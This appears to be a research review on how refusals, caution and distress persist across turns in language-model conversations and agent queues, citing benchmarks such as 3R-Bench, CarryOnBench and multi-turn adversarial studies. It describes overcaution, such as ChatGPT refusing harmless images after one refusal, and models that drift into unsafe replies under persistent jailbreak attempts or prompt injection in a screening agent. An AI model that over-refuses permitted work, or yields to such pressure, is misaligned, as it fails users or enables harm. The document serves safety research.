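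The user rejected Gemma's answer before every new reply, so by the eighth turn the context window held seven rejections and seven earlier replies, many of them already distressed. Gemma's growing distress could reflect a state building up, but it could also be a response to the accumulated rejections or a copy of its own outbursts. The screening agent, by contrast, faces one early attack followed by ordinary applications. In a comparable experiment, the user would reject a few answers, then move on to solvable puzzles to see how long the frustration lasted.

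The large differences between models suggest that training matters more than anything common to all language models. Before they were trained as assistants, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models expressed similar levels of distress. That training increased distress in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Soligo and colleagues then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated replies, which cut the share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. Adding reassuring text to the prompts was less effective. It lowered the average frustration score in three-turn conversations from 4.3 to 2, but 10.5% of replies still scored 5 or more.

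Researchers have studied suspicion less than frustration, and most of that research concerns models that suspect a test, not an attack. Brennan and Cheong (2026), in *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents*, propose measuring the same agent repeatedly as a conversation grows longer, to detect drift in its behaviour. Researchers could track suspicion this way, but they would need a control session, because if signs of suspicion grew over a series of test-like questions, the model might only be drawing a reasonable inference from more evidence.

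Voicing a suspicion may have little effect on what a model does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. It also cites Nayan and colleagues (2026), who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. If the same holds for attacks, the agent could mention possible manipulation in every assessment after application 9 and still give each applicant the right score. A researcher who counted only the remarks would overestimate the carryover.

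### Deleting the trigger or the reaction

Suppose hostile text in application 9 has made the agent more likely to flag application 30. To find out what sustains the effect, a researcher can script the assessments of applications 10 to 29 in neutral language, so that they add no suspicion of their own. That leaves three possible routes: the model attends to the hostile text, it attends to its own written reaction to that text, or its activations for the applications in between carry a signal forward. Three experiments can distinguish these routes because each route would produce a different pattern of results.

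| Experiment | The model looks up the hostile text | The model reads its own reaction | Internal numbers relay a signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete application 9, keep the agent's reaction, and process the session again | Effect disappears | Effect remains | Effect disappears |
| Keep application 9 and replace the reaction with a neutral assessment | Effect remains | Effect disappears | Effect remains |
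| Process the whole session, then block access to the stored numbers for application 9 | Effect disappears | Effect remains | Effect remains |

The routes could combine, so an effect might shrink without disappearing. Each version also needs its own control session with an ordinary ninth application, because the editing itself could cause a change, for instance by leaving an odd-looking warning about an application that is no longer there.

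No published study appears to have run these experiments with an attack as the trigger. Some work comes close, but Wan and colleagues deleted more than the agents' reactions when they shortened the agents' histories, and Geng and colleagues removed only the most relevant sentences from a long text.

Soligo and colleagues came closest to separating a reaction from its cause. They took 20 highly frustrated replies from Gemma and cut each one at the first emotional expression. They also cut the replies to number puzzles 20 tokens in, before any emotional language. Another model paraphrased the fragments, and six models then continued them. Starting from the neutral fragments, the assistant version of Gemma produced highly frustrated text in 6% of continuations, compared with 2% for the version without assistant training and none for the assistant versions of Qwen and OLMo. Gemma can therefore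 produce the reaction without emotional words in the current reply to copy, though it rarely does. But the researchers designed the test to compare stages of training, and it covers only the rest of one reply, so it doesn't show whether frustration lasts into the next task.

An operator could run the two editing experiments on a commercial model that accepts an altered conversation history. Blocking access to stored numbers requires an open model, since commercial providers don't normally let customers change their models' internal computations.

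## How far a refusal spreads to later requests

Researchers can also test how far a refusal spreads by inserting one into a conversation history and checking which kinds of later request the model handles differently. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, using 3R-Bench, a collection of 150 real cybersecurity questions.

### Forged refusals before real questions

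The questions come from Security Stack Exchange, a public question-and-answer site. The researchers shortlisted 300 of 13,765 suitable posts, and three security experts agreed on 50 benign, 50 ambiguous and 50 high-risk questions. A benign question has a clearly defensive, educational or authorised purpose. An ambiguous question involves a technique that both attackers and defenders use, or leaves out whether the person has permission. An answer to a high-risk question could directly enable an attack. In one high-risk post, a person testing their own website with a password-guessing tool asks how to make the guesses seem to come from many addresses.

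The eight models were Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), MiniMax M2.5, GLM-5 and Qwen3-Next 80B. GPT-5.6 Sol, itself one of the eight, labeled each response as a refusal, bounded help, full compliance or a provider block. Bounded help is useful but leaves out the part that would make an attack work. Three experts reviewed 200 of the labels and, after discussion, confirmed them all.

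In the precedent experiment, the user asks a question three times and receives the same forged reply after each of the first two. The forged reply either refuses or accepts. The table shows the results for the 50 ambiguous questions, with 400 pairings of model and question in each row.

| Before the question | Full compliance | Bounded help | Refusal | Provider block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 301 (75.3%) | 76 | 9 | 14 |
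| Two forged refusals | 231 (57.8%) | 128 | 35 | 6 |
| Two forged acceptances | 324 (81.0%) | 57 | 7 | 12 |

Full compliance fell by 17.5 percentage points (95% interval 12 to 23) after the refused precedent and rose by about 6 points after the accepted one. Most of the lost compliance was replaced by bounded help, so counting only outright refusals would have missed most of the change. For the screening agent, the equivalent might be a hedged or incomplete assessment with no flag.

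All eight models complied less after the forged refusals, but the size of the drop varied widely. Qwen3-Next went from fully answering 48 of the 50 questions to 46, while GLM-5 went from 38 to 19, mostly because it gave limited help instead of full answers. The two Claude models refused none of the questions when asked directly, but after the forged refusals Opus refused eight and Sonnet six.

Each model answered each question only once per condition, so Yang and colleagues repeated parts of the experiment. With 20 questions, five models and three responses each, full compliance was 93.0% when the user asked directly, 74.3% after refusals and 90.0% after acceptances. The drop after refusals appeared again, but the gain after acceptances did not. In another check, with ten ambiguous questions and all eight models, the drop after refusals was between 9 and 13 points in each of three rounds.

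An earlier version of the paper gave compliance rates of 62.0% after forged refusals and 85.1% after forged acceptances, and those figures still circulate. They exclude cases with provider blocks. They also compare the two forged histories only with each other, so they don't show that most of the gap comes from the refusals.

Answers to the benign questions hardly changed. Models fully answered them in 398 of 400 cases when asked directly and in 397 of 400 after two forged refusals. The other three responses gave limited help, and no model refused. This was a demanding test of whether models copy earlier refusals, because the context held two examples of an assistant declining the same question.

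When the researchers put forged acceptances before the high-risk questions, the models fully complied about half the time, much as they did when asked directly. The researchers did not put forged refusals before these questions.

### Does the earlier example have to match?

The forged acceptances in the main experiment were much longer than the refusals and contained an answer to the question that a model could reuse. Yang and colleagues therefore ran a control on 20 questions with forged replies of matched length, about 200 words each. They also added a history in which the assistant had helped with an unrelated request, a password reset. Models fully complied in 67 of 160 pairings after refusals of the same question, 108 after the unrelated acceptance and 123 after acceptances of the same question.

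Compliance was 26 points higher after replies that accepted an unrelated request than after replies that refused the same question, even though the unrelated acceptance contained no answer to reuse. Accepting the same question added only another 9 points. Whether the earlier replies accepted or refused therefore seems to matter more than their content, at least when the comparison is with refusals of the same question.

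However, the control did not include a refusal of something unrelated, which would be closest to the screening agent's situation. The agent objects to one applicant's document and then assesses another's. In 3R-Bench, the user asks the same question again after two refusals. Some of the extra caution may be a response to that persistence, which the next applicant has not shown.

### Caution without a refusal

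Yang and colleagues also tested a scripted dialogue in which the assistant had never refused. Over six messages, the assistant explains the task, discusses whether it is feasible and provides a limited proof of concept (a small demonstration that a technique works). The user then says that someone has reviewed the proof of concept and asks for another. The researchers ran this dialogue with 25 questions of each type on all eight models.

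| Type of question | Full compliance, asked directly | Full compliance, after the dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 199 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Ambiguous | 144 of 200 | 99 of 200 |
| High-risk | 102 of 200 | 64 of 200 |
| All | 445 of 600 (74.2%) | 343 of 600 (57.2%) |

Here compliance with the benign questions fell by about 10 points, less than for the others. The researchers suggest that one reason may be that a longer conversation helps some models judge what the user is building up to. They note that the drop doesn't establish that the models recognised harmful intent, because compliance with benign questions fell too. The final message might also have contributed, because it makes a person who had asked a general question seem to want a second demonstration, which may be a more questionable request than the original.

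The models again differed widely. Opus gave 72 full answers out of 75 before the dialogue and 37 after it. Sonnet fell from 67 to 20 and MiniMax from 46 to 15. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra complied more often after the dialogue. Part of this increase may be due to provider blocks, which stopped 29 of the direct questions to these two models but none of the requests that followed the dialogue.

Yang and colleagues searched the responses for phrases about earlier steps or answers in the conversation. These appeared in 54.3% of the responses that had turned from full compliance into refusal, and in 4.7% of those that stayed compliant. This fits the idea that the dialogue prompted the refusals, but the difference could also arise because refusals usually give reasons and helpful answers needn't. When the user said instead that the proof of concept had not worked, the difference was much smaller, 30.9%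 against 23.0%. The researchers devised the search after seeing the responses and did not validate it.

The size of the drop is also uncertain. The earlier version of the paper reported a fall from 501 to 172 out of 800, or 41 percentage points, for ambiguous and high-risk questions when the user said the proof of concept had failed. For the same types of question and the same kind of ending, the drop in the current figures is 17.5 points, from 246 to 176 out of 400.

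### When the model did not write the refusal

A forged history gives every model the same earlier text and lets the researcher choose the next question. This avoids the main problem with the conversations that Simhi and colleagues modelled as a Markov chain, where a refusal was also a sign that the next question would be dangerous. But a model may treat a reply written by someone else differently from its own.

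Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this with harmless preferences, such as independent video games or blockbusters. They first found questions that a model answered consistently. In one test, they then inserted an earlier reply taking the opposite view and had the user ask for a final answer. In 28% of these cases, Claude Opus 4.5 went back to its usual preference but, when asked whether any of its earlier text had been inserted, said the text was its own. A forged reply can therefore lose influence even when the model does not identify it as forged. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) also reports that models with assistant training recognise and react to text they generated themselves.

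Wang and colleagues found that the model went back to its usual answer mainly because of a clash with its own preference. Forged refusals of questions that a model would normally answer create a similar clash, so the drop of 17.5 points may understate the effect of a genuine refusal. But the forged refusals concerned exactly the question the user then repeated. A genuine refusal usually concerns something worse than the next request, which could make its effect weaker.

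A model can answer wrongly when asked whether it wrote the earlier replies. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in 3R-Bench, said it had not written almost every programming transcript that Wang and colleagues showed it, including most of its own successful ones.

Jordan avoided the problem by letting the models write their own refusals. Besides the requests for critical opinions, the study used requests from public safety tests that a given model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Five models had at least 20 such requests, and all five complied less often after first refusing a different request from the same category. The published differences imply drops of about 6 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 28 for Gemini 3 Flash, with the other three in between.

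This is the closest available evidence on how a model's own refusal affects a different request. Having the model answer an ordinary question first made little difference to these requests, so the extra turn alone probably doesn't explain the drop. The individual figures are rough because each model answered each request once per condition, and two of the five models had only 30 and 36 requests. The type of request also matters. After an unrelated refusal, Claude Opus 5 became more willing to give critical opinions, but its compliance on its 30 safety-test requests fell by about 17 points.

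### Twenty requests in one scenario

Yuan and colleagues also used the models' own earlier replies in their test, MS-XSB, which has 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each. The settings include fictional worlds, games and university courses. Every prompt is safe within its scenario, but many would look unsafe outside it. In one scenario, a student debating controversial questions for an ethics course asks whether it is justifiable to kill one person to save five.

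All four models complied less as the scenarios went on, and Qwen2-VL did worst, falling from just under 40% to 27%. These figures are running averages, which understate the decline. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 70% over the first five prompts and 56% over all twenty, so it averaged only about 51% over the last fifteen. Qwen2-VL averaged about 23% over the same fifteen.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model's replies gradually drift from what the scenario calls for, and that feeding them back as context makes the drift worse. A simpler explanation could be that prompts that were safe only because of the scenario became more doubtful once its description was missing. The model received that description only on the first turn, so by turn 20 it had only its last four replies to indicate that the user was a student on an ethics course.

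The researchers also ran the prompts without the earlier replies. Full compliance generally fell further, though it should have risen if old refusals were the main cause of new ones. Outright refusals stayed about the same or dropped slightly for three models, and rose sharply for DeepSeek-Coder. For these prompts, the earlier replies seem to have provided useful context more than they made the models cautious. MS-XSB shows that models become less helpful over a long run of borderline requests, but it is weak evidence that one refusal leads to the next.

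### Borderline requests and harmless ones

In these tests, caution after a refusal spread mainly to borderline requests. Full compliance fell by 17.5 points on ambiguous security questions and by 0.25 points on benign ones. Jordan found that compliance dropped on requests that a model sometimes answered and sometimes refused. Compliance can't fall much further on requests that a model nearly always refuses. In a pilot with Haiku 4.5, Jordan found that compliance with such requests changed by no more than 4 points after the model had refused a larger version of them.

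The same pattern would appear if a refusal made the model more cautious about every request by the same amount, because a model that is nearly certain to answer has to become much more cautious before its behaviour changes. The pattern therefore doesn't show that models can tell which later requests deserve suspicion.

The 3R-Bench figures allow a rough check of whether forged refusals affect all requests equally. The check uses odds, the number of full answers for each response that fell short. For ambiguous questions, the odds fell from 3.04 when the user asked directly to 1.37 after forged refusals, a factor of about 0.45. The benign questions started at 398 full answers to 2 others, or odds of 199. The same factor would lower those odds to about 90, or roughly four incomplete answers in 400, and the experiment found three. The results therefore fit an equal effect on all requests about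 as well as they fit a model that separates harmless requests from doubtful ones.

This matters for a queue in which most items are harmless. Suppose the screening agent normally wrongly flags 2% of ordinary applications and 20% of odd-looking ones, and an attack multiplies the odds of a flag by about 2.2, as in 3R-Bench. The rates would rise to roughly 4% and 36%. The increase would be much larger for each odd-looking application, but if 36 of the 41 applications after the attack were ordinary and five looked odd, each group would receive about 0.8 extra false flags on average. The flag rates and the mix of applications are invented, and the factor of 2.2 comes from repeated security questions, but the example shows why near-perfect results on benign requests don't rule out extra false flags in a long queue. With 400 responses to 50 questions, 3R-Bench could not reliably detect a rise of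 one percentage point in the error rate.

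## How caution ends: clarification, repetition and pressure

In the main 3R-Bench experiment, the user responded to two refusals by asking the same question again. Real users often do more, such as explaining the purpose of a harmless question that sounded dangerous, or continuing to press for help with a harmful aim. Explanation and pressure can both end a model's caution, though the evidence on pressure is more mixed.

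### Explaining a harmless purpose

In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) built CarryOnBench to test whether models become more helpful once a misunderstood user explains. The benchmark starts with 398 requests from SORRY-Bench that look harmful, each paired with a harmless purpose. These purposes come from an earlier collection in which 21 people judged whether each request was safe in a given context. In one example, a user who asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media is taking a marketing course.

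The user's later messages fall into seven types. In three, the user clarifies by explaining the purpose, repeating the request in light of that purpose, or moving to a related question that serves it. In two, the user challenges the model by complaining that it is too cautious or by rewording the original request. Messages of the last two types, such as "I see" and "Let me think", add no information. The researchers combined these types into 5,970 conversations of 4 to 12 turns, half of them the model's replies. Two-thirds of the conversations contained at least one clarification. Another model wrote the user's messages to fit each conversation, and human raters rated 82.1% of a sample as natural.

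Zheng and colleagues tested all 14 models on the full set. They scored each conversation against a checklist of information that would serve the harmless purpose, because counting refusals would miss a model that stops refusing but still gives no useful information. The lists averaged 18 items and left out anything that could help someone do harm. Suppose the marketing student's list has 20 items, such as how parody accounts should identify themselves. The first reply covers four items and scores 20%. The second covers six, including two from the first reply, so the conversation has now covered eight different items and scores 40%.

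The first reply covered 10.5% to 37.6% of the list, depending on the model. When the user stated the purpose in the opening message, a single reply covered about 25% to 72%, so the models had withheld information they could provide. By the end of the conversation, coverage was 37.0% to 75.2% with clarification and 15.3% to 49.6% without it. The table shows four of the models.

| Model | First reply | Purpose stated at once | Whole conversation, no clarification | Whole conversation, with clarification |
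|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 15.3% | 52.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 28.5% | 49.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 29.6% | 67.6% | 44.1% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 49.6% | 75.2% |

GPT-OSS-120B was the least helpful of the 14 models at the start. Its score rose fivefold when the user gave an explanation but changed little without one. A test of first replies alone would have missed this. Without an explanation, Qwen3-Next still gained 19 points, about four times as much as GPT-OSS-120B.

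Thirteen of the 14 models covered more of the list after clarification than when the user stated the purpose at the start. Zheng and colleagues conclude that context built up over a conversation can work better than stating the purpose at once. However, they compared the combined content of two to six replies with a single reply. In conversations with clarification, each later reply covered about 32% of the list on average. When the user stated the purpose at the start, the single reply covered 53%, averaged over the published scores for the 14 models.

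In a reply-by-reply comparison, a model that learned the purpose late gave less than one that knew it from the start. Caution left over from the first reply could be one reason. But the follow-up questions were often narrower than the original request, and some of the later replies answered messages such as "I see", which call for very little. To isolate any leftover caution, a researcher would have to give the model the same request, with its purpose explained, both with and without an earlier refusal in the context.

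### Recovery that goes wrong

Zheng and colleagues describe lock-in, where a model remains less helpful after clarification than it is when the user states the purpose from the start. Their example is DeepSeek-V3.1, which they say rarely updates its assessment of the user's intent. The evidence for this is weak, because DeepSeek's score after clarification was only 1.3 percentage points below its score when the purpose was stated from the start, and it rose by 36.6 points over the clarified conversations.

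In unsafe recovery, a model becomes more helpful but also gives harmful answers. GPT-5.2 rated each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and a conversation counted as harmful if any reply scored 4 or higher. For Qwen3-Next, 9.4% of first replies were harmful, but 65.0% of the conversations with clarification contained a harmful reply. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 7.9% and 12.2%.

Part of this increase is due to length, because a conversation with six replies has more chances to contain a harmful one. Conversations without clarification had the same range of lengths, but their worst replies were less harmful on average (3.3 against 3.9 with clarification for Qwen3-Next, and 1.7 against 2.1 for Haiku). The ratings may also be too severe, because the rating model's prompt included the user's instruction and the reply but not any purpose explained earlier. The rater may therefore have marked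 some legitimate answers as harmful.

The other failure is redundant recovery, in which later replies mostly repeat earlier ones. In conversations with clarification, the share of covered items that had already appeared rose from 36.2% at turn 4 to 77.4% at turn 12. GPT-5-mini repeated itself the most and GPT-OSS-120B the least. Much of this difference may be because GPT-5-mini covered 37.6% of the list in its first reply and so had less left to add.

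### Complaints, pauses and hard refusals

Zheng and colleagues compared the types of message by measuring how far the reply to each one differed from that model's average reply. Explaining the purpose raised coverage of the list by 16.4 points, asking again with the purpose in view raised it by 14.9, and moving to a related question raised it by 8.6. Explanation alone was safer than asking again, adding 0.32 to the harmfulness rating rather than 0.84.

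Replies to complaints and rewordings covered 7.1 points less than average and were no less harmful, so insisting that the model was wrong did not recover the missing help. Replies to messages such as "I see" and "Let me think" scored lower still, about 15 to 16 points below average. The researchers suggest that models treat a user who pauses as more suspicious than one who argues. A simpler explanation is that "Let me think" asks for nothing, so a short reply with no new information is appropriate.

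The study also tested whether a firm refusal at the start keeps the rest of a conversation safe. Zheng and colleagues sorted conversations into three groups by how much of the checklist the first reply covered, from nothing to more than half of what the model gave when it knew the purpose. After clarification, all three groups had similar average harm ratings, between 3.0 and 3.3, so the firm refusals had brought no lasting safety gain. The conversations that began with a firm refusal also had the largest increase in useful information once the user explained.

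The first reply still had some influence. In a separate analysis that controlled for the number of clarifications, a first reply covering 10 points less of the list was associated with a final score about 6 points lower. Part of this association is built in, because items in the first reply count towards the final score. Each extra clarification added about 10 points, enough to make up the difference. The harm rating of the first reply also predicted the final harm rating. This finding is compatible with the result for hard refusals because the groups were based on usefulness, and a useless first reply is not always the safest one.

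### A hostile user who keeps going

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) studied the opposite kind of user, one who has a harmful aim and never gives up. It tested three open models with two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user and wrote each new message in response to the conversation so far. Llama Guard 4, a text classifier, labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

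They numbered the opening request as depth 0, so the assistant's replies fall at odd depths. Depth 11 is its sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. For the short conversations, they generated two alternatives at every turn and followed all of them, which produced 2,048 paths. They repeated this ten times for each model and request. Following every path to depth 101 would be impossible, so for the long conversations they sampled 2,500 single paths per model and request. The table shows the share of replies labelled safe at the first, sixth and fifty-first reply.

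| Model | Medical request | Weapons request |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90% → 46% → 28% | 100% → 55% → 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% → 43% → 22% | 100% → 61% → 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 85% → 38% → 15% | 100% → 52% → 36% |

The safe share, averaged over the six combinations, fell from 96% to 49% by the sixth reply, then more slowly to 31% by the fifty-first.

Such a decline doesn't require a model to give way more and more easily. Suppose that an unsafe reply follows a safe one 16% of the time, and that a safe reply follows an unsafe one only 7% of the time, however long the conversation has lasted. This is the kind of two-state chain that Simhi and colleagues used for refusals. If 96% of first replies are safe, the safe share at reply *n* is

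*s*(*n*) = 0.30 + 0.66 × 0.77<sup>*n*−1</sup>

which gives 48% at the sixth reply and 30% at the fifty-first. The two percentages are chosen to fit the averages, so the close match is not evidence that the models work this way. It does show that the averages are compatible with a model that slips occasionally and then tends to stay unsafe. Salmani and Lewis report some further decline near the end of the long conversations, which fixed chances would not produce.

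Salmani and Lewis also found that the classifier rated the user's messages as safer over time, while the assistant's replies became less safe. If the assistant had reacted only to the latest message, its replies should have become safer too. They suggest that the earlier hostile requests and the assistant's own concessions, which were still in the context, kept influencing it. But a mild follow-up question can still serve a harmful aim, as they acknowledge, so the classifier may have underestimated the harm in the later messages.

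The study covers only two requests and relies on one automatic classifier, so it can't show how common the decline is. It also lacks control conversations of the same length with a harmless user.

Caution can lapse even when the persistent user isn't hostile. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) covers 2,550 test conversations with 17 chatbots, in which a user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then declined each recommendation to seek outside help. The researchers counted how many times the user could decline before the chatbot stopped recommending it. Flagship models were among both the most and the least persistent, and all four Claude models were among the least. Yet in CarryOnBench the two Claude models had the smallest increases in harmful replies, so a model that maintains one kind of caution may quickly drop another.

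### Refusals that hardened

A much smaller experiment found mostly the opposite of what Salmani and Lewis saw. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) trained an attacker model and used it against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each of the three faced five harmful objectives, for a total of 15 conversations of up to ten rounds. Three models rated every reply from 1 (a hard refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

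The attacker succeeded in four conversations, three times in the first round and once in the second. The other 11 ran for all ten rounds. Their ratings varied early, then settled at 1 or 2 in rounds six to ten. Owiredu-Ashley suggests the models may have detected the persistent hostile intent and refused more firmly.

This is only a hint, because each pairing of model and objective had just one conversation. The attacker was also unreliable. It refused three times to write an attack, and in earlier trials of up to 30 rounds it gradually dropped its objective and began thanking its target. If its later attacks were weaker, the target models could have refused more firmly without becoming more cautious.

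Each conversation ended as soon as the attacker succeeded, so the later rounds include only conversations in which the model had resisted so far. The loss of the most compliant conversations would by itself lower average compliance after the first rounds.

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of 13 models acting as agents with software tools in settings such as finance and office work. It counted a run as unsafe if the agent carried out or enabled an action that the policy prohibited. GPT-4o failed in 5% of runs when limited to one turn and in 22% at full length. Mistral Large 3's rate rose from 18% to 58%, while GPT-5.6 Sol's reached only 2%. Because one prohibited action makes the whole run unsafe, these rates can't fall as runs get longer, so they don't show whether an agent became less careful from one turn to the next.

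An early refusal doesn't guarantee later caution in agents either. Asif and colleagues found that some agents refused at first but carried out a prohibited action later in the same run. This was uncommon in the strongest models and much more common in the weaker ones.

### New information and the assistant's own record

These results conflict less than they seem to. In CarryOnBench, a clarification gives the model a reason to reconsider by supplying a plausible harmless purpose for the request. The useful information barely increases when the user complains instead, which gives the model no such reason. The hostile user in the long conversations also had no legitimate purpose to reveal, yet the models gave in.

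Zheng and colleagues counted useful, harmless information, whereas Salmani and Lewis counted unsafe replies. Harm ratings in CarryOnBench also rose when the user explained nothing, by 0.2 to 1.8 points on the five-point scale. Pressure could therefore make a model less safe without making it much more helpful. The hostile conversations were also far longer, with up to 51 replies instead of six, although much of the decline had happened by the sixth reply.

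Another possible explanation is that models tend to continue the pattern of their own earlier replies. Salmani and Lewis let each conversation continue after an unsafe reply, so at depth 101 most assistants had already given unsafe answers. In ADVERSA, a model that reached round ten had gone nine rounds without a successful attack. The tendency would make models less safe over time in the first study and keep them refusing in the second. In 3R-Bench, though, forged refusals had a clearer effect than forged acceptances.

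This explanation is untested, and the models also differed. The long conversations were with fairly small open models, while ADVERSA tested leading commercial ones. A researcher could test the explanation by replacing the assistant's unsafe replies with refusals, keeping the user's messages the same, and checking whether the next reply becomes safer.

### A queue in which nobody explains

If the screening agent wrongly flags application 10 after the attack in application 9, no one corrects it. The applicant can't reply, and the agent next reads application 11, from someone else. The closest match in CarryOnBench is a conversation without clarification, where models kept providing much less than they could. The match is loose because the user there kept returning to the same request, whereas each application is a new document.

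The employer can explain some things in advance. In CarryOnBench, stating the purpose in the first message raised average coverage from 24% to 53%. But an employer writing instructions before the batch starts has to guess which harmless oddities the agent will find suspicious, whereas a user who clarifies later can respond to the actual misunderstanding.

A document can also contain its own explanation. Application 12 might include a note saying that a file converter produced the strange characters at the top. In CarryOnBench, every explanation was true because the researchers had assigned the purpose beforehand. The screening agent can't check the note, and a dishonest applicant could write the same words. Readily accepting explanations helps misunderstood users, but it could also make the agent easier to deceive when the explanation comes from a stranger's file.

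The kind of pressure seen in the long conversations is less likely in this queue, because independent applicants don't see the agent's assessments and so can't adjust their next attempt. Asif and colleagues measured how much such feedback helps an attacker by comparing a hostile user who could read the agent's last response with one who couldn't. With feedback, 22% of runs were unsafe for GPT-4o and 4% for Claude Opus 4.6. Without it, the shares were 11% and 1%. An agent that answers e-mails is more exposed, because a sender can read its refusal and write again. If the agent handles all its mail in one session, that exchange also stays in the context window while it answers other senders.

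The main remaining influence on the screening agent is its own record of earlier assessments. Any extra caution would probably fade if the agent assesses applications 10 and 11 normally, and could last longer if it flags them. None of these experiments followed a model through a series of unrelated harmless items after an attack, so they can't show which outcome is more likely or how many applications the caution would last.

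## Safety software that keeps a whole session restricted

In *The Violation State*, DeVilling gave ChatGPT a forbidden request, followed by a series of unrelated, harmless ones. Nearly every harmless image request failed for the rest of the session. The experiment tested ChatGPT as ordinary users see it, so the results reflect the safety software around the model as well as the model itself. Such software can keep a session restricted even when the model itself does not stay cautious.

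### A watermark, then a coffee cup

DeVilling ran 40 sessions by hand on 14 November 2025, when ChatGPT used GPT-5.1. Thirty began with a watermarked photograph from a property listing. DeVilling asked ChatGPT to remove the white text, then to draw a clean version of the room without copying the photograph, and ChatGPT refused both requests. DeVilling included the second request because ChatGPT sometimes offered such a drawing and then declined to produce it. These 30 sessions continued with four requests for unrelated images and one for computer code, always in the same order. The other ten sessions were controls and contained only these five requests.

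| Request, in order | Refused after the watermark exchange | Refused in control sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Modern kitchen | 29 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Cosy bedroom | 29 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Abstract pattern in blue and gold | 28 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Coffee cup on a table | 30 of 30 | 0 of 10 |
| Python function for mortgage payments | 0 of 30 | 0 of 10 |

ChatGPT refused 116 of 120 image requests after the watermark exchange (96.7%) and none of the 40 in the control sessions. The four images it produced after the exchange came from four different sessions, so every exposed session had at least three refusals. If the exchange had made no difference, the chance of such a complete split between exposed and control sessions would be about one in 850 million.

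No study of models alone has found anything close to this for harmless requests. In 3R-Bench, forged refusals barely changed the answers to harmless questions.

The coffee cup was the only image ChatGPT refused every time, though it has nothing to do with property photographs. It also came last, when the conversation usually contained five earlier refusals. Because the order never changed, the experiment can't show whether the subject of a request or its position affected ChatGPT's refusals.

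The control sessions show that ChatGPT would normally draw all four images, but they contained no photograph and no earlier turns. A closer control would begin with an unmarked photograph and an edit that ChatGPT allows. Without one, it is unclear whether the refusals, the copyrighted picture or the presence of any uploaded photograph caused the later failures.

### Ten minutes without fading

The block did not weaken within a session, though the sessions were short. An average of 4.2 minutes passed between the trigger and the last image request, and the longest reported gap was 9.3 minutes. DeVilling reports refusal rates of 97.5% in the first two minutes, 98.1% between two and five minutes, and 96.4% after that. Some sessions also hit a rate limit, a temporary cap on how many images a user can request. After the limit expired, 47 of 48 requests still failed.

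These time figures are less reliable than the main count. They add up to 117 refusals instead of 116, and they cover all 120 requests even though, according to a note in the paper, DeVilling did not systematically record times in the first 20 sessions. Elsewhere the paper lists three successful images instead of four and says the kitchen request never succeeded, although it did once. An earlier count that missed the kitchen image would explain all the counting errors, but not the missing times. The order of the requests is better evidence against fading, because the fourth image request failed at least as often as the first.

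DeVilling has published the transcripts, so other researchers could check the refusal count. No one appears to have published a replication, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced a fix. One person ran and classified every session, in one product on one day. OpenAI has released several newer models since then, so the result may not describe ChatGPT today.

### A flag, or a filter that reads the whole history

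DeVilling offers two explanations. The software may store a flag when it detects the watermark request and then reject every later image request in that session. Alternatively, without storing a flag, it may send the whole conversation to a filter with each image request. The filter could then mistake the coffee cup request for another attempt to copy the photograph, because the photograph and the refusals are still in the conversation.

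DeVilling's evidence for a flag is that the block did not fade, rate limits did not clear it, and a request for code succeeded. But a filter that reads the conversation history would produce the same results. The watermark exchange is still in the history after nine minutes and after a rate limit, and a filter that applies only to the image generator would not block a request for code.

DeVilling takes the four successes as evidence for the filter, since a flag should block everything, while a filter can wrongly block or wrongly allow a request. But four cases are too few to settle the matter, and a flag might only make the image filter stricter, which would still let a few requests through.

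The language model itself may also have refused, imitating its two earlier refusals. DeVilling counted any reply that said a request violated content policies, so the counts don't show which part of the product refused. In 13 of the 30 exposed sessions, however, ChatGPT wrote that the request was harmless or that earlier messages had caused the block, and four times it suggested opening a new chat. This suggests that something other than the language model was responsible, but the evidence is weak because the model has no access to the software around it, and its explanations may be guesses based on the conversation.

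A researcher could help separate these explanations by deleting the watermark exchange without leaving the session, because only a stored flag would remain once the text was gone. The researcher could also add enough harmless conversation to push the exchange out of the context window. DeVilling suggests varying the length of the history through the API, the interface that lets developers' programs use a model. DeVilling also proposes telling ChatGPT to forget the previous image, but this would be less informative because it leaves both the old text and any flag in place.

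### Refusals that last as long as the text

Anthropic documents restrictions like those described in DeVilling's second explanation. Its recent Claude models run with classifiers that look for potentially harmful requests. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and saved memory. A document can therefore trigger a restriction even if the user typed nothing objectionable.

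According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, after a classifier refusal through the API, refusals continue until the developer removes or rewords the turn that caused the first one, or clears the whole history. The classifier may judge each request separately, but the developer's program resends the old text with every new request. The restriction then lasts as long as the flagged text stays in the conversation, even if the session itself is not flagged.

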